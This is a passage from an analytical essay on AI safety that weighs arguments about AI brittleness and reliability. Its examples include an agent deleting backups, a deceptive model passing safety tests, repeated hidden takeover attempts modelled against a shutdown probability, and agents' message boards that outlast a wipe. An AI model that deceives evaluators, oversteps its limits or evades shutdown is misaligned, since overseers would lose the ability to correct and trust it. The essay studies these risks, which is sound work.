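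The skeptic and her colleague each make a mistake in their second remarks. She assumes that an unusual disk makes the agent incompetent, but the agent frees space as efficiently as ever on the disks with links. He assumes, without giving any evidence, the symmetry claim that anything that hurts the agent's ability must also hurt its rule-keeping.

If they say which kind of brittleness they mean, they can agree on what to do. Giving the agent read-only access to the backup drive would prevent the deletions, and guarding against the theft can wait until the agent gets better at long tasks. They may still disagree about whether an unfamiliar situation could lead the agent to start a long harmful plan, and about how well it would recover from its mistakes along the way. Both questions are about how two kinds of brittleness combine, and the company could test them on a copy of its system.

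### One success or no failures

The two engineers also need different amounts of evidence. A tester can show that an agent is able to break into a server with one successful break-in, even after 500 failures, but to show that it won't, the tester has to rule out every break-in that might happen later.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, separates two differences between safety research and most AI research that people often confuse. Most AI research tries to show that a system can do something, while safety research has to show that it won't do something. Most AI research also reports average performance, while safety research needs to limit the worst outcomes. A study can get one of these right and the other wrong, for example by looking for dangerous behaviour but reporting only how the model did on average across the attacks.

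If a tester runs an agent n times and sees no violation, the tester can be 95% confident only that the violation rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without a violation. Those runs must also resemble the agent's real work, and even then they prove little about what an attacker could make the agent do.

Aviation regulators aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't propose such a number for AI because it would mean little without accident records, well-defined faults and stable conditions, which AI lacks. Navaie argues that the evidence for a safety claim should be stronger the more serious and harder to reverse the possible harm is. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can prove a general-purpose system safe, and aims instead to make safety claims easier to check,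 as a clinical trial does for claims about a drug even though it can't cover every patient.

Safety researchers don't yet seem to meet this standard. In a pilot study of ten papers on alignment, Navaie found that nine discussed the remaining risks or uncertainties, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. Navaie was the only rater, and because the sample was so small, the true share of papers citing an independent check could be as high as 28%.

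Navaie also warns that passing a safety test may itself be evidence of deception, since a model hiding its aims would pass. That's correct, but easy to exaggerate. Suppose that before the test a model has a 90% chance of being safe, a 9% chance of being openly unsafe and a 1% chance of being deceptive. Safe and deceptive models always pass, and openly unsafe ones pass a tenth of the time. After a pass, the chance of deception rises from 1% to about 1.1%, but the total chance that the model is unsafe falls from 10% to about 2%. The test is still worth running, though it can't reduce the part of the risk that comes from deception.

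Whoever claims that something will never happen has the heavier burden of proof, whether or not they are defending a safeguard. "AI is too unreliable to cause a catastrophe" is such a claim, and a thousand failed attempts support it in the same limited way that a thousand clean runs support a safety claim.

### Who needs a perfect record?

The skeptic can reasonably reply that a single lapse isn't a catastrophe. An AI would need a long chain of successes to seize power or build a weapon, so the AI is the one that has to avoid any failure.

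Barak makes a similar point about human attackers. Someone trying to get past a model's refusals needs to succeed only once, but someone trying to avoid detection has to do so "in every query". If each query has a 1% chance of being detected, the chance of getting through 300 queries undetected is about 5%. Barak's case that humanity could survive a hostile superintelligence depends on friendly AI systems having more resources than hostile ones, and the essay doesn't use the point about detection to argue that a catastrophe is impossible.

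The skeptic's answer is stronger than it first looks because a plotting AI has to stay hidden. A mistake that exposes the plan is harder to undo than a bug in a program, since the AI can't easily make people forget what they saw. Like the storage agent's rule about backups, secrecy must be kept at every step and can't be restored once broken. A secret plan should therefore suffer more from error compounding than an ordinary project of the same length.

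The rejoinder is that the AI may get many attempts. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and c the chance that it fails in a way that makes people stop all further attempts. If neither happens, the AI tries again. The chance P that it eventually succeeds satisfies

P = s + (1 − s − c)P,

which gives P = s / (s + c). Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If half of all attempts lead people to shut everything down, the AI eventually succeeds about 2% of the time. If only one attempt in a hundred does, it succeeds half the time, and if only one in a thousand does, 91% of the time.

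So the skeptic's answer works when people notice failed attempts and act on them. That depends at least as much on monitoring and the willingness to switch off something useful as on the AI's brittleness. Stopping one attempt may not be enough, since other copies of the model, or models at other companies, may continue. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents' message board in that incident came back after a wipe.

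The formula also leaves out learning. An AI that keeps what it learned from a failed attempt has a higher s next time, but people who investigate the same attempt can raise c. The skeptic's argument is probably strongest for plans that need visible physical work, such as building a weapon. The rejoinder seems strongest for attempts that take little effort and look like ordinary faults, such as testing whether a network has an unlocked door.

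### Are reliability and safety one problem?

A more hopeful argument denies that anyone has to choose between these worries:

1. People won't use AI for important work unless it does what they intend and stays within its limits.
2. The methods that make AI do its work reliably also make it stay within its limits.
3. So AI will become safer as it becomes more useful.

Barak accepts much of this, writing that "safety and alignment are AI capabilities" and that they will matter more to customers as models do more on their own. But Barak rejects the conclusion. The first of the essay's six thoughts is that AI safety won't solve itself, because markets and institutions adapt slowly and the technical work takes time.

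Narayanan and Kapoor also agree with the first premise. They predict that poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense", although they want regulation to reinforce the market. They cite self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo, which reportedly had a strong safety culture, became the leader, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They point out that social media went differently, since it's hard to trace a social harm to one company's algorithm and the companies arguably gave safety too little attention.

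The market therefore works best on failures that customers can see and trace. The storage company's customers would leave if the agent wiped their backups. But if the agent read their private files to work out which ones mattered, they might not notice, and might be pleased with how well it had tidied up.

The hopeful argument has to overcome the kinds of brittleness that would prevent Barak's goal of "robust reasonable compliance". This means an AI should follow its written rules exactly where they are clear, and elsewhere interpret them as a jury of ordinary people would. It should do so even outside its training distribution and when an opponent supplies part of its input. Barak says that nobody yet knows how to achieve this for high-stakes uses, where an AI might need to comply at least 99.999% of the time.

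The argument is partly right about distribution shift, because some safe behaviour takes the same skill as the work itself. Refusing requests does not take the same skill, and Li and colleagues' models learned to do tasks in rewritten text without learning to refuse requests in it. The argument is weak for adversarial fragility, because capability has not reliably predicted how well models resist attack.

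"Reliability" may itself be more than one problem. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier round of their tests, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported that larger models tended to be more robust and better at judging their own chances of success, but were sometimes less consistent. If these were one problem, all three should have improved together. The researchers also use "safety" to mean limited harm when something fails, so the drop in violations among newer models is little evidence about their goals.

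They expect reliability to keep lagging behind accuracy, but they give several reasons they could be wrong. Other people might choose different measures. Very high accuracy might make the pattern of the remaining errors unimportant, although they think this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy in high-stakes work. Slow progress might also be fast enough, since agents would be fully reliable in three years if the trend continued in a straight line. They doubt it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

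In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue that a truly general intelligence would step back and question an order once carrying it out had become absurd. On this view, the fear of an all-powerful AI that follows orders with mindless literalness contradicts itself, and incidents that look like rebellion show the limits of AI's generality. They mean brittleness under distribution shift, since the trouble starts when the world departs from what the system expected. They doubt that giving a model a body, tools or the ability to learn from results would be enough to make it question its plans, and they don't claim that progress will remove the danger.

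The argument is weak because it assumes that an AI that questioned its orders would reach a conclusion people liked. The AI might decide that both the order and the safety rule were absurd. Recognising harm also doesn't guarantee avoiding it. Choi and Kwon's models stuck to actions whose harm they could predict.

### Will ability pull ahead?

The most pessimistic argument expects the gap to widen:

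1. The world corrects an AI's mistakes about how to get things done, even in new situations.
2. Nothing similar corrects its goals in situations that its training left out.
3. Powerful AI will meet such situations.
4. So its abilities will hold up there, but its good behaviour won't.

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky made versions of this argument in their 2022 essays. The argument depends on distribution shift throughout. Jailbreaks are therefore poor evidence for it, since they rely on someone searching for a weakness. They also aren't clear evidence of a widening gap, because some models have become much harder to break.

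A related worry is that today's methods work but will stop working. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent training on human feedback, thinks that better grading of models' work will help for the next few generations. But he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, according to the summary in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He hopes that AI systems will find the solution themselves during a period of very fast progress. Barak had argued against relying on this, because by the time an AI can do expert safety research, companies will already have put powerful agents to work everywhere.

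Much of this disagreement is about how much we can learn from today's models about later ones. Barak assumes that future systems will be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of current ones, so people can develop and test safety methods now. Anyone who shares that assumption will expect a smaller shift than Soares does. The forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about the same question in November. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, lists among their main disagreements how relevant it is that current AIs mostly "seem to be pretty nice". Good behaviour today is evidence about the future only to the extent that the future resembles today, and a far more powerful AI would have options that no current model has.

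Grace's essay replies to Yudkowsky's older argument that human values are "fragile". According to Grace, Yudkowsky argued that leaving a single thing out of an AI's goals could ruin the future. An AI whose goals left out boredom, for example, might repeat one perfect moment forever. "Fragile" has yet another meaning here, because it refers to how bad the result is if the goal is slightly wrong, rather than to how behaviour changes with conditions.

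Grace answers that a system trained on a lot of data doesn't make that sort of mistake. A face without a nose looks terrible, so human faces could be called fragile too, but AI systems that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. If AI learns values as well as it learns faces, the remaining errors may be harmless.

This is a good reply to the idea that an AI will forget a whole part of what people care about. It's less convincing against distribution shift, because those generated faces resemble the photographs the system learned from. An AI that searched every possible future for the one it rated highest might also find one it had overrated, much as training can exploit a faulty reward model in FAR.AI's argument. Grace also grants that an AI could have almost any values if it understood its situation and only pretended to share people's values.

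If brittleness means only failure under distribution shift, the pessimistic conclusion follows only for situations that developers can't add to training. Those may well include the rare situations where a mistake would matter most, but it doesn't follow that safety will fall behind in everyday work.

An AI that steadily pursues the wrong goal isn't brittle in any of the four senses. Narayanan and Kapoor define misalignment in much this way, as a system working as designed or commanded when the design or command didn't match what people wanted. Suppose the storage agent had learned to free as much space as possible and treated backups as waste. It would delete them with or without a saboteur's note, on familiar disks and strange ones, in the first job and the hundredth, and in every run. A brittle system does well until some condition changes, but this agent never protects the backups. Hägele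 and colleagues would classify its errors as bias. If it behaved well only during tests, someone comparing its scores before and after release would record a distribution shift, even though its goal had stayed the same. Making such an agent more reliable would only make it better at deleting backups. The Hugging Face break-in may partly be a case of this, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

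The table shows how each argument fares under each kind of brittleness, with the kinds it most needs in bold.

| Argument | Adversarial fragility | Distribution shift | Error compounding | Sampling variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is too unreliable to be dangerous | Holds only if people can find and use the AI's weaknesses in time | Weak, because ability can survive in a new situation | **Holds for long plans, until agents improve or get enough retries** | Weak, because the next attempt may succeed |
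| AI is too unreliable to trust | Holds for refusals, but a catastrophe also requires other defences to fail | **Holds if the failure rate stops falling and no backup limits the damage** | Holds for rules that an agent must keep at every step and can't repair | Holds over very many runs, unless a check stops violations first |
| Reliability and safety are one problem | **Mostly fails, because capable models aren't much harder to attack** | **Holds where safe behaviour takes skill, and fails for simple refusals** | Doubtful, because agents can learn to repair task errors but not violations | Partly holds, because steadier output can help both |
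| Ability becomes robust and safety doesn't | Doubtful, because some safeguards have become much harder to break | **Holds if training can't include the situations that matter** | Plausible if training rewards only the final result | Plausible where people can keep the best run but must live with the worst |
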